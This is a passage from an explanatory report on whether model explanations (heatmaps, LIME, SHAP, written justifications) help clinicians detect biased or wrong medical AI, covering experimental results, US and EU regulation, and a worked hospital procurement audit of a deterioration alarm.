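The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations along with the ratings, while the other 231 saw only the ratings. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia.

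On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or took away, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Ratings alone | Ratings with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases the patients did not have, as one would expect if clinicians believed a model that predicted pneumonia for every 80-year-old.

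The explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points (before rounding), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect, increased the loss slightly, or reduced it by more than half. Even with a reduction of 7.2 points, the clinicians would have done about 4 points worse with the biased model than with no model. The 1.5-point gain from adding explanations to the standard model could also easily be due to chance.

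The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the areas of an X-ray that most influenced the model. Unlike the LIME and SHAP charts in sections 2 and 3, they did not hide the bias. For the biased model, they highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, such as low-density bone in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had thought the explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model.

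To notice the bias in such a heatmap, however, a clinician has to infer from a coloured patch over the bones that the model is using the patient's age, and then that it would flag possible pneumonia in any old patient. Many participants had no reason to look for this, since nearly 67% did not know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. It also reports that the researchers thought text might work better than images.

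A SHAP chart whose longest bar is labelled "age" would show the model's reliance on age more directly. But pneumonia is more common in old people, so a clinician might find that bar reasonable. Trials of comparable size that gave clinicians SHAP charts of a biased model are hard to find, so it remains unclear whether such charts help clinicians notice bias.

The participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34, and they answered a web survey instead of treating patients. In practice, they could have examined the patient again or ordered another test, but they would have had less time to study a heatmap.

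### One patient at a time

Bias is also hard for clinicians to notice because it is a pattern across patients, and they see one patient at a time. In the running example, suppose the model predicts a 20% risk for old patients with a high heart rate when the real risk is 10%. A doctor who sees one such patient recover learns almost nothing, since the model predicts that four in five will. Among 20 such patients, two would deteriorate on average, rather than the four the model predicts. But even if the 20% figure were correct, two or fewer would deteriorate about a fifth of the time, so a doctor who kept careful count would still not know whether the model was wrong.

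An explanation could in principle help clinicians notice a biased model before enough outcomes have accumulated to reveal the bias, but only if the reason it shows for a prediction looks suspicious to them.

### LIME and SHAP charts of an unfair loan model

People did notice bias in an experiment where the suspicious input was plainly visible. For *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) recruited 818 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning, to judge a model that recommended whether to grant loans. The model was trained on the census income data from sections 2 and 3. It used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and favoured men. In one of the seven scenarios, a man and a woman were otherwise identical, but only one got the loan.

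In the first part of the study, each participant saw one of six kinds of chart and answered questions about what drove the decisions, whether the model seemed fair and whether they trusted it. These are the average scores for four of the charts:

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
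| Separate curve for each input | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for this, as people with better comprehension tended to see more bias in the model, and those who saw more bias tended to trust it less. When the analysis controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant separate effect on trust.

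This result is encouraging because lower trust is the right response to an unfair model. It also shows why a hospital shouldn't judge an explainer by whether it raises trust, since an explainer that reliably exposed faults would lower trust in every faulty model.

The separate curves in the last row are ICE curves for one applicant, which are recommended in section 4 for finding interactions. They contain more information than a bar chart, but readers have to work out for themselves how much each input matters. In a follow-up experiment, Kaufman and colleagues made each input's importance explicit, and participants then understood the model better and saw more bias.

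In another follow-up, making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the chart's design, so that people perceived less bias in the same model, also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations. A vendor could therefore make an unfair model more acceptable by choosing a different chart, without using the deceptive models described in section 3.

The study compares chart designs more than explainers. To keep the comparison fair, Kaufman and colleagues used the same numbers and the same order of inputs in every chart wherever they could, with SHAP's order as the default. The LIME chart's high comprehension score therefore supports its layout, not LIME's calculations. The participants were also judging loans, where most people would object to any use of sex. Clinicians use sex and age legitimately every day, so a bar for sex in a medical chart might not bother them.

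### Advice that is right ten times out of twelve

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest large experiment, which tested a model that was sometimes wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. The researchers showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each of skin growths and asked whether each growth was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Participants judged every photograph both with and without the model's prediction, which was right for 10 of the 12.

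Participants saw one of four things: the prediction and the model's confidence in it, a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written justification by a language model, GPT-4V. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| Shown to participants | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
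| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written justification | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The invented doctor above showed the same pattern, deferring to the model more often regardless of who was right. When the model was wrong, the written justifications did significantly more harm than the prediction alone. They applied real criteria too generously, for example by describing a harmless mole as asymmetrical after the model had wrongly called it a melanoma, but they rarely mentioned features that weren't there.

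Compared with the prediction alone, a written justification adds 4.8 points when the model is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. A biased model may be right that often for one group but not for another.

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in a large group and 50% in a small one, and the figures in the table apply to both. With predictions alone, users' accuracy would rise by 6 points for the large group and fall by 3 for the small one. With written justifications, it would rise by 10 and fall by 4. The explanations would widen the gap between these changes from about 9 points to 14, yet they would appear helpful in a study that pooled all patients.

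Xu and colleagues avoided this fault in their own model by training it to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. With its help, the difference in participants' accuracy between skin tones shrank from 3.3 points to 1.7. They cite an earlier experiment with doctors, by Groh and colleagues, in which a model that was 84% accurate narrowed the gap between skin tones and one that was 47% accurate widened it. In both experiments, fairness probably depended on the quality of the model's advice rather than on how that advice was explained.

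Medical students reacted much as the public did. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, analysed 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the model was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the model was wrong. The students overtrusted the model when it gave explanations, acting as if it were 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

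### Were the doctors immune?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, and wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes clinical expertise as a firewall against the model's errors. The experiment is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

The doctors had a much harder task than the public. They had to name the disease from a photograph, without the patient's history. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without the model, so their accuracy could not fall much further. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the model would be overrelying on it, but their accuracy would not change. To rule out overreliance, the researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the model's wrong answers.

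The same task was also done by 320 medical students, and more of them than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning that they gave no right answers in the cases where the model was wrong. This measure has a similar weakness, because with two such cases and an 11.5% chance of being right in each, a person who never looked at the model's advice would count as deferential 78% of the time. The label therefore partly measures a lack of skill, which helps explain why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the advice.

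Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the model's prediction alone, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points when a written explanation came with it. But a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in a study of 153 doctors (p = 0.27), so it doesn't show that explanations held them back.

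Wrong advice did mislead radiologists in another experiment. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a medical journal's picture quiz. One group worked alone. The others got advice from the language model GPT-4, either as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group that worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that got a single diagnosis.

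Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice don't strongly support their conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with only its answer. With a list of suggestions, they gave its wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

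GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), so some of the benefit came from better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but another, limited to cases where GPT-4 was always right or always wrong across formats, found no significant effect.

### What an explanation adds to a bare prediction

Many studies compare clinicians who see a model's prediction and an explanation with clinicians who see neither, so any improvement may come entirely from the prediction. Experiments that add the explanation separately tend to find that it has a small effect.

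*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another study it reviews, 45 emergency physicians could use a model with heatmaps during their actual work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so they avoided overreliance but also got no benefit.

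Averages can hide opposite reactions, as in the partial dependence plots of section 5. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation, which showed similar parts of scans from the training data. The improvement from the explanation was not significant. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations were added, another's fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with the model every time, with and without explanations.

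Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them were mostly right, though other studies have found that such reports do not reliably reflect behaviour. Explanations made participants more confident in their own estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model or how often they relied on it appropriately.

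The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so these clinicians would have done better on average by always using its estimate. With explanations, they ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. They had no training in judging fetal age by eye, which may be why the model was so much more accurate than they were. A hospital that worried only about overreliance would overlook the accuracy lost when clinicians ignore better estimates.

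Confidence scores can also affect how much clinicians rely on a model. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 health professionals, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images with a model that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores raised their trust but also led to overreliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. Overreliance could be a bigger problem with a biased model, because a learned bias may produce high confidence scores in the cases where the model is wrong.

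### Wrong and conflicting explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested whether a model's dose recommendations and explanations helped clinicians choose insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared them with an expert panel's doses. The average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the model's dose and 0.89 with explanations as well. The improvement over working alone was significant, but the additional improvement from explanations was not. Less experienced clinicians improved the most.

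For ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that each input appeared with another input's number. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for less experienced clinicians. This suggests that clinicians do read explanations and that nonsensical ones can discourage them from following good advice. But the researchers measured benefit by combining the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so they counted it as harm when a doctor sensibly became less confident because the explanation made no sense.

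Another concern is that He and colleagues adjusted the normal explanations to agree with medical knowledge, which can make a biased model harder to notice. They used a relative of SHAP that also covers pairs of inputs, then added medical rules, for example that a rise in blood sugar should not count towards a lower dose. With these rules, experts judged 74.3% of the explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model did lower some doses when blood sugar rose, the rules would tend to remove this from the explanation, and a clinician would lose the chance to notice the fault.

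Section 2 showed that LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same patient. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units how they would react to such a disagreement. They saw alerts from a model that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead, along with the top three factors according to two explainers. In one case, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm came first in one explainer's list and was missing from the other's.

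The clinicians were not very worried when explainers disagreed, provided that the alert was accurate. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to check on a patient. But the researchers had chosen only alerts that turned out to be correct. On a ward, nobody knows yet whether an alert is correct, and a disagreement between explainers could be an early sign that something is wrong with the model. If clinicians disregard the disagreement, somebody else has to investigate it.

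### What the studies measure

Ud Din and colleagues' systematic review covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. It sorts the results of studies that measured each outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
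| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, which is the outcome most relevant to bias. Only six studies tested it, and their results were inconsistent. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. The studies with positive results used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think, for example by presenting the case for opposing diagnoses.

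The row for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations. The review lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although nearly all of it came from the prediction rather than the explanation. In the row for trust, the review counts higher trust as a success whether or not the model deserved it, but in a study of a biased model, higher trust would be a failure.

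Most of the studies are small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the review rated only eight as having a low risk of bias in their methods. Attribution methods, such as heatmaps, LIME and SHAP, were by far the most common. They often improved clinicians' opinions of a model, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts did better in several studies. In one study of 27 ophthalmologists, how well they thought they understood an explanation often differed from how well they actually did, so high satisfaction in a survey is weak evidence that clinicians understand the explanations.

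### Who benefits, and when to show the explanation

The case for explanations is strongest when the model is accurate and the clinician is inexperienced. Junior clinicians improved most in the insulin study. Khanna and colleagues found that overconfident novices gained 9.9 points across all cases, including those where the model was wrong. A senior nurse told Rahman and colleagues that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. The interviews also suggest that explanations matter most while people are getting to know a tool.

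Explanations can help specialists too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% accurate when explanations were added, a significant difference. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations also raised dermatologists' confidence and trust. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, doctors with written explanations were better at knowing when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model.

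People who gain most from good explanations often lose most from bad ones. The junior clinicians in the insulin study were also the most vulnerable to shuffled explanations. Skill does not guarantee protection either. Khanna and colleagues found that competent students with a sensible degree of doubt lost 12.4 points when the model was wrong; the explanation led them to abandon their initial good judgement.

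One proposed remedy is to ask clinicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the model's. Xu and colleagues showed half the participants the model's advice first, and this half did worse than the other when the advice was wrong. Among doctors given written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, though this measure has the weakness described above. Averaged over all cases, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy, because the model was usually right. Asking first therefore seems to protect against wrong advice with little effect on overall accuracy, at least if clinicians have time to do it properly.

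Asking clinicians for a diagnosis before they see the model's also gives the hospital a record of their judgment that the model hasn't influenced. In the X-ray experiment, a clinician working through three biased vignettes was unlikely to notice that the model suspected pneumonia in every old patient. A hospital that stored thousands of first diagnoses could compare them with the model's and see that the two disagreed far more often about patients over 80. It would then have to check those patients' outcomes to find out who was right.

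## What should a hospital ask for before it relies on an explained model?

A hospital should ask for evidence of how often the model errs in each group of its own patients, and what its clinicians do when the model is wrong. An explanation can help investigate a problem, but it can't replace this evidence. Some ethicists would go further and refuse any clinical model whose outputs can't be explained.

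### Does clinical AI have to be explainable?

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They trace the two sides of the debate to the philosophers Alex John London, who puts accuracy first, and Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the basic principles of medical ethics.

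The case for accuracy is that doctors already prescribe paracetamol and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, because the drugs have proved effective. London adds that results from rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them, and that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

Critics reply that a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to the clinic, while a model's accuracy may not carry over to another hospital in the same city. One model outperformed eye specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many photographs it could not grade. The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard, because drug trials follow what happens to patients, whereas developers have tested many models only on past records. Good results on past records don't guarantee good care, as the pneumonia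 networks in section 6 show.

The best argument for explanations is that clinicians need a model's reasons to know when to disagree with it. Evidence-based medicine requires them to judge whether a general finding applies to a particular patient. For example, a doctor might not prescribe lithium to someone whose age or ethnicity was barely represented in the trials.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same check on an opaque model if the doctor has a description of the patients in its training data. They also point out that a wrong prediction can come with a sensible-looking explanation. They accept the case against opaque models that act without a clinician, but a ward alarm only prompts a nurse to look at a patient.

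Neither side's argument justifies trusting a model just because it comes with a SHAP chart, but the hospital can test what each argument requires. If good performance is enough, the model has to perform well on this hospital's patients when its staff use it. If clinicians need reasons, those reasons have to help them catch errors, and the experiments in section 7 suggest that they often don't.

### What the American rules require

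The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its nonbinding guidance of 29 January (FDA, 2026) sets out four conditions that decision-support software must meet to avoid counting as a device. The fourth is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA's page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still listed it as final in September.

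A ward alarm can't meet the fourth condition, however good its explanations are, because staff are unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects deterioration from hourly heart rate and oxygen readings. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), shows that enforcement can depend on timing. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but the rules apply if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours.

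For less urgent software, a SHAP chart would supply only part of what the FDA recommends. One of the agency's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA counts it as a device because doctors can't see which variables influenced the advice, which inputs the program used, or details of the data such as patients' ethnicity. A chart could help show which variables influenced the advice, but it would not describe the data.

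The guidance does not cover what a device maker must prove, so the hospital should ask the vendor for the FDA's marketing authorisation and the studies that supported it.

Separate federal rules cover electronic health records. The federal health IT office, ONC (2024), revised the certification criteria for decision support in its final rule of January 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the information developers had to supply by the end of that year, including the model's use of demographic data, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and a description of its training and test data. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals and that the government expected the disclosures to help clinicians assess algorithms for fairness.

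The requirement applies to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). A hospital that buys its alarm elsewhere may get none of this information. The office, now called ASTP/ONC, has also proposed removing these "model card" requirements entirely, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, published on 29 December 2025. This was still a proposal in late August 2026. A hospital can protect itself by writing the same list into its contract.

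### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most medical AI qualifies because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

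An alarm already on the market in August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital that buys an alarm in 2027 therefore can't count on the Act to secure the information it needs.

Once the duties apply, the vendor will have to supply instructions for use. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* advises developers that explainability techniques directly provide some of this information. The Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires vendors to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency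 to rely on it too much.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it does not apply to an alarm that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, but the classification the right depends on won't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little effect before then. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that the right matters only where EU data protection law doesn't already give a right to an explanation.

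The next table shows how far a SHAP or LIME chart would satisfy each rule, and whether the rule requires a test for bias:

| Rule | Would a chart satisfy it? | Does it require a test for bias? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Not for an alarm; in part for less urgent software | No, but it recommends telling clinicians about groups in which the software is untested or unreliable |
| US certification rule | No, because the listed facts concern the whole model | It relies on disclosure and sets no pass mark |
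| AI Act, Article 13 | In part | Only results by group, "when appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 14 | In part | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | In part, because the person must also learn what role the AI played | No |
| AI Act, duty on bias | No | Vendors must have practices to detect, prevent and correct it |

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC wants Article 86 explanations to include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. A SHAP chart would provide some of this, but it wouldn't show patients whether the model treats people like them worse.

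### Running the alarm on the hospital's own records

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an alarm that predicts deterioration within 24 hours and uses SHAP to show which inputs contributed most to each prediction. Before seeing any results, the hospital should write down what counts as deterioration, which score sets off the alarm, and which findings would make it decline the purchase. This makes a bad result harder to excuse later.

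The hospital then runs the model on 10,000 of last year's admissions, using only information that staff had entered by the time of each prediction. It includes each patient once, because some patients are admitted repeatedly. In a Toronto evaluation, *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration*, Kauffman, Lazarević and colleagues (2026) built a model for a hospital that treats patients recovering from acute illness. About 923 of the 2,711 discharges they used involved patients who had been there more than once.

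Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many alarms are right as the threshold changes. A model that guessed at random would score about 0.22 on their data, the share of patients who deteriorated. Their model scored 0.738, but 0.396 without the repeat patients. Removing the same number of discharges at random lowered the score only to 0.705.

Part of the drop may have occurred because new patients deteriorated less often than repeat patients, which lowers this measure even if the model predicts equally well. The AUC, which doesn't depend on how often patients deteriorate, fell less, from 0.840 to 0.769. Even so, a buyer who saw only the first figure would expect too much for new patients.

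In the invented purchase, 600 of the 10,000 patients deteriorated. The alarm caught 480 of them and also sounded for 930 patients who stayed well, so about one alarm in three was correct. If the early-warning score that nurses already use catches as many patients with the same number of alarms, the hospital has no reason to buy the new alarm.

The errors by group, counted as in section 3, are:

| Group | Patients who deteriorated | Missed | Patients who stayed well | False alarms |
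|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 4,800 | 240 (5%) |
| 65 or over | 400 | 60 (15%) | 4,600 | 690 (15%) |
| Women | 300 | 63 (21%) | 4,700 | 470 (10%) |
| Men | 300 | 57 (19%) | 4,700 | 460 (10%) |
| Ethnic majority | 540 | 99 (18%) | 8,460 | 846 (10%) |
| Ethnic minority | 60 | 21 (35%) | 940 | 84 (9%) |

The difference between men and women is small. Older patients' higher risk may explain the difference by age, since even a perfectly calibrated model can miss more young patients (section 5). The hospital should therefore check calibration before it blames the model.

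The result by ethnicity should stop the purchase, at least until the vendor finds the cause. The alarm misses 35% of minority patients who deteriorate, compared with 18% of the majority. Because only 60 minority patients deteriorated, the 95% confidence interval for that 17-point gap is wide, from about 5 to 29 points. The hospital would need records from more years or from other hospitals to narrow it. It would need them even more to check smaller groups, such as older minority women, of whom only 15 or 20 may have deteriorated.

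### When the recorded outcome is biased

These counts treat the hospital's records as the truth, which is a problem if "deterioration" means transfer to intensive care and doctors transfer old patients less readily (section 5). Suppose they transfer 90 of every 100 critically ill younger patients but only 60 of every 100 older ones, and the model has learned from such transfers:

| | Younger | Older |
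|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 100 | 100 |
| Transferred | 90 | 60 |
| Transferred, and the alarm sounded | 72 | 48 |
| Not transferred, and the alarm sounded | 3 | 10 |
| Missed, according to the records | 20% | 20% |
| Missed in reality | 25% | 42% |

In the records, the alarm performs equally well across age groups, although it misses far more of the older patients who are critically ill. The 13 correct alarms for patients whom doctors did not transfer also appear as false alarms. As with the care-management algorithm (section 2), no explainer can reveal this.

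The Toronto model has a similar limitation. Kauffman and colleagues used transfer to an emergency department as the outcome because their old record system could supply it reliably. The model's patterns made medical sense, with higher risk for a fast pulse and fast breathing, and the researchers take this as a sign that the findings are sound. But they say they can't distinguish real deterioration from clinicians' responses to worrying vital signs. A very thin patient, for instance, may look ill and so be more likely to be transferred.

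To look for this kind of bias, the hospital can repeat the counts with cardiac arrest or death as the outcome. It can also ask clinicians who haven't seen the scores to judge which patients were critically ill. They would review a random sample of records that includes patients who weren't transferred to intensive care. Some older patients decline intensive care, so reviewers should note treatment limits before they call a missing transfer unfair. If they find many more missed patients in one group, the vendor should retrain the model on a better outcome measure. Reviewers will still miss patients whose symptoms nobody recorded.

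### Checking interactions and explanations

The hospital should also list a few interactions that its clinicians suspect, such as age with heart rate, and compare predicted with observed risk for each combination. A short list is better than testing every pair. If the hospital tests 20 pairs at the usual 5% level and none of the interactions is real, it has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. It can use a second set of records to check any interaction it finds.

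If the model clearly overestimates the risk for old patients with a high heart rate, as in the second follow-up in section 4, the vendor should correct the predictions before the hospital buys the model. The check can only find interactions that someone thought to list, and it can't explain why the model learned them.

A hospital needs more than a plausible one-way plot. In the Toronto model, the partial dependence plot for pulse began to rise at about 80 beats per minute and rose faster between 95 and 110. Kauffman and colleagues also fitted regressions with one input at a time, which agreed with SHAP on the direction of the four main effects. Both checks average over patients of all ages, so neither shows whether a fast pulse means the same at age 60 as at age 90.

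To check the SHAP reasons that the alarm displays, the hospital needs the vendor's background data, number of SHAP samples, random seed and coding of age. It can then explain the alarm's predictions for the same 200 patients several times, using SHAP with first all patients and then patients of similar age as the background, and LIME at several kernel widths. The 200 should include patients the alarm missed.

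If the top reason changes when only the random seed changes, the hospital should not show the explanations to nurses, though it could still buy the alarm without them. If a feature with no obvious medical meaning, such as type of insurance, has a large attribution, the hospital should stop the purchase until the vendor can justify it. The hospital should also stop the purchase if the vendor refuses to disclose the settings or allow these tests. Agreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't show that the model is unbiased, for the reasons in sections 2 and 3.

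### Testing the alarm with clinicians

The next test uses the hospital's own nurses and doctors. Some see the alarm, some see the alarm with its reasons, and some work without it. As section 7 showed, the cases must include wrong advice, and the hospital needs separate results for those cases. The FDA distinguishes following incorrect advice from failing to act because no prompt came, so the test has to include both false alarms and deteriorating patients for whom the alarm does not sound.

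Suppose nurses working alone recognise 60% of deteriorating patients in time. With the alarm, they recognise 85% when it sounds but only 40% when it doesn't, because they take silence as reassurance. The alarm sounds for 80% of deteriorating patients, so overall they recognise

$$0.80\times 85\%+0.20\times 40\%=76\%$$

For the ethnic minority, the alarm sounds for only 65%, and the same calculation gives 69%, compared with 77% for the majority. The alarm would help both groups but create a gap of about 8 points between them.

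The vendor could argue that delay would lead to deaths in every group. That argument is serious if the only alternative is no alarm, but much weaker if a corrected version or a competing product could be ready within months. The hospital should certainly stop if the test suggests that any group would be worse off. With these figures, a group would be worse off if the alarm missed more than about 56% of its deteriorating patients.

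If the reasons make clinicians more likely to accept wrong alarms and don't help them in other ways, the hospital should leave the reasons out. A test on written cases can't show how nurses will respond after months of alarms that are wrong two times out of three, so the hospital also needs a trial on a few wards.

### What to tell the person at the bedside

The FDA recommends putting the information that matters most to the decision first and providing further detail separately. For this alarm, the first screen might read: "High risk of intensive care or death within 24 hours. About one in three patients with this alarm deteriorate. Last heart rate entered five hours ago." The age of the reading matters because the patient's condition may have changed since.

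If the screen shows reasons, it should describe them as inputs that raised the model's estimate, because a nurse might otherwise read "on oxygen" as a cause of the danger. A second screen can give the alarm's definition of deterioration, the patients the hospital tested it on, the groups in which it missed more cases, and the uses the vendor did not design it for.

Staff also need to know that the alarm misses one deteriorating patient in five, so they should keep doing their ordinary checks when it is silent. Training has to cover this, since a silent alarm shows no message.

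### Monitoring after deployment

An alarm that helps prevent deterioration will look less accurate in the hospital's records, because the patients it helps are counted as false alarms. Suppose prompt treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 480 patients whom the alarm correctly identifies. Only 240 of the 1,410 alarms will then be recorded as correct, or 17% instead of 34%. The 120 missed cases will be counted against 360 deteriorations instead of 600, which raises the share missed from 20% to 33%.

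To avoid this problem, the hospital can introduce the alarm on one ward after another in random order and compare deaths and cardiac arrests on wards with and without it. Once every ward has the alarm, the hospital can no longer make this comparison, but it can still track how often the alarm sounds in each patient group, how quickly staff respond, and whether missing data or new equipment has changed the model's inputs. If nurses take longer to reach older patients after the same alarm, the hospital has found unfair treatment that tests of the model alone could not reveal.

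Checks on small groups require data from a longer period. With 60 deteriorations a year in the ethnic minority, a quarterly report would cover about 15, and a miss rate of 35% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. A miss rate for the past 12 months, updated each quarter, would be more useful.

The hospital has to store each patient's score with the model version and inputs that produced it. European hospitals also have a legal basis for using sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, because the European Parliament and Council extended that basis to organisations that use high-risk systems. It applies only where using the data is strictly necessary, and under safeguards.

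The hospital should repeat the record tests on every update of the model before it reaches the wards. Retraining on data collected after the alarm was introduced is particularly risky. If staff rescued many old patients with a high heart rate because the alarm sounded, a new version could learn that such patients usually do well and stop sounding for them. The pneumonia model learned the same about patients with asthma.
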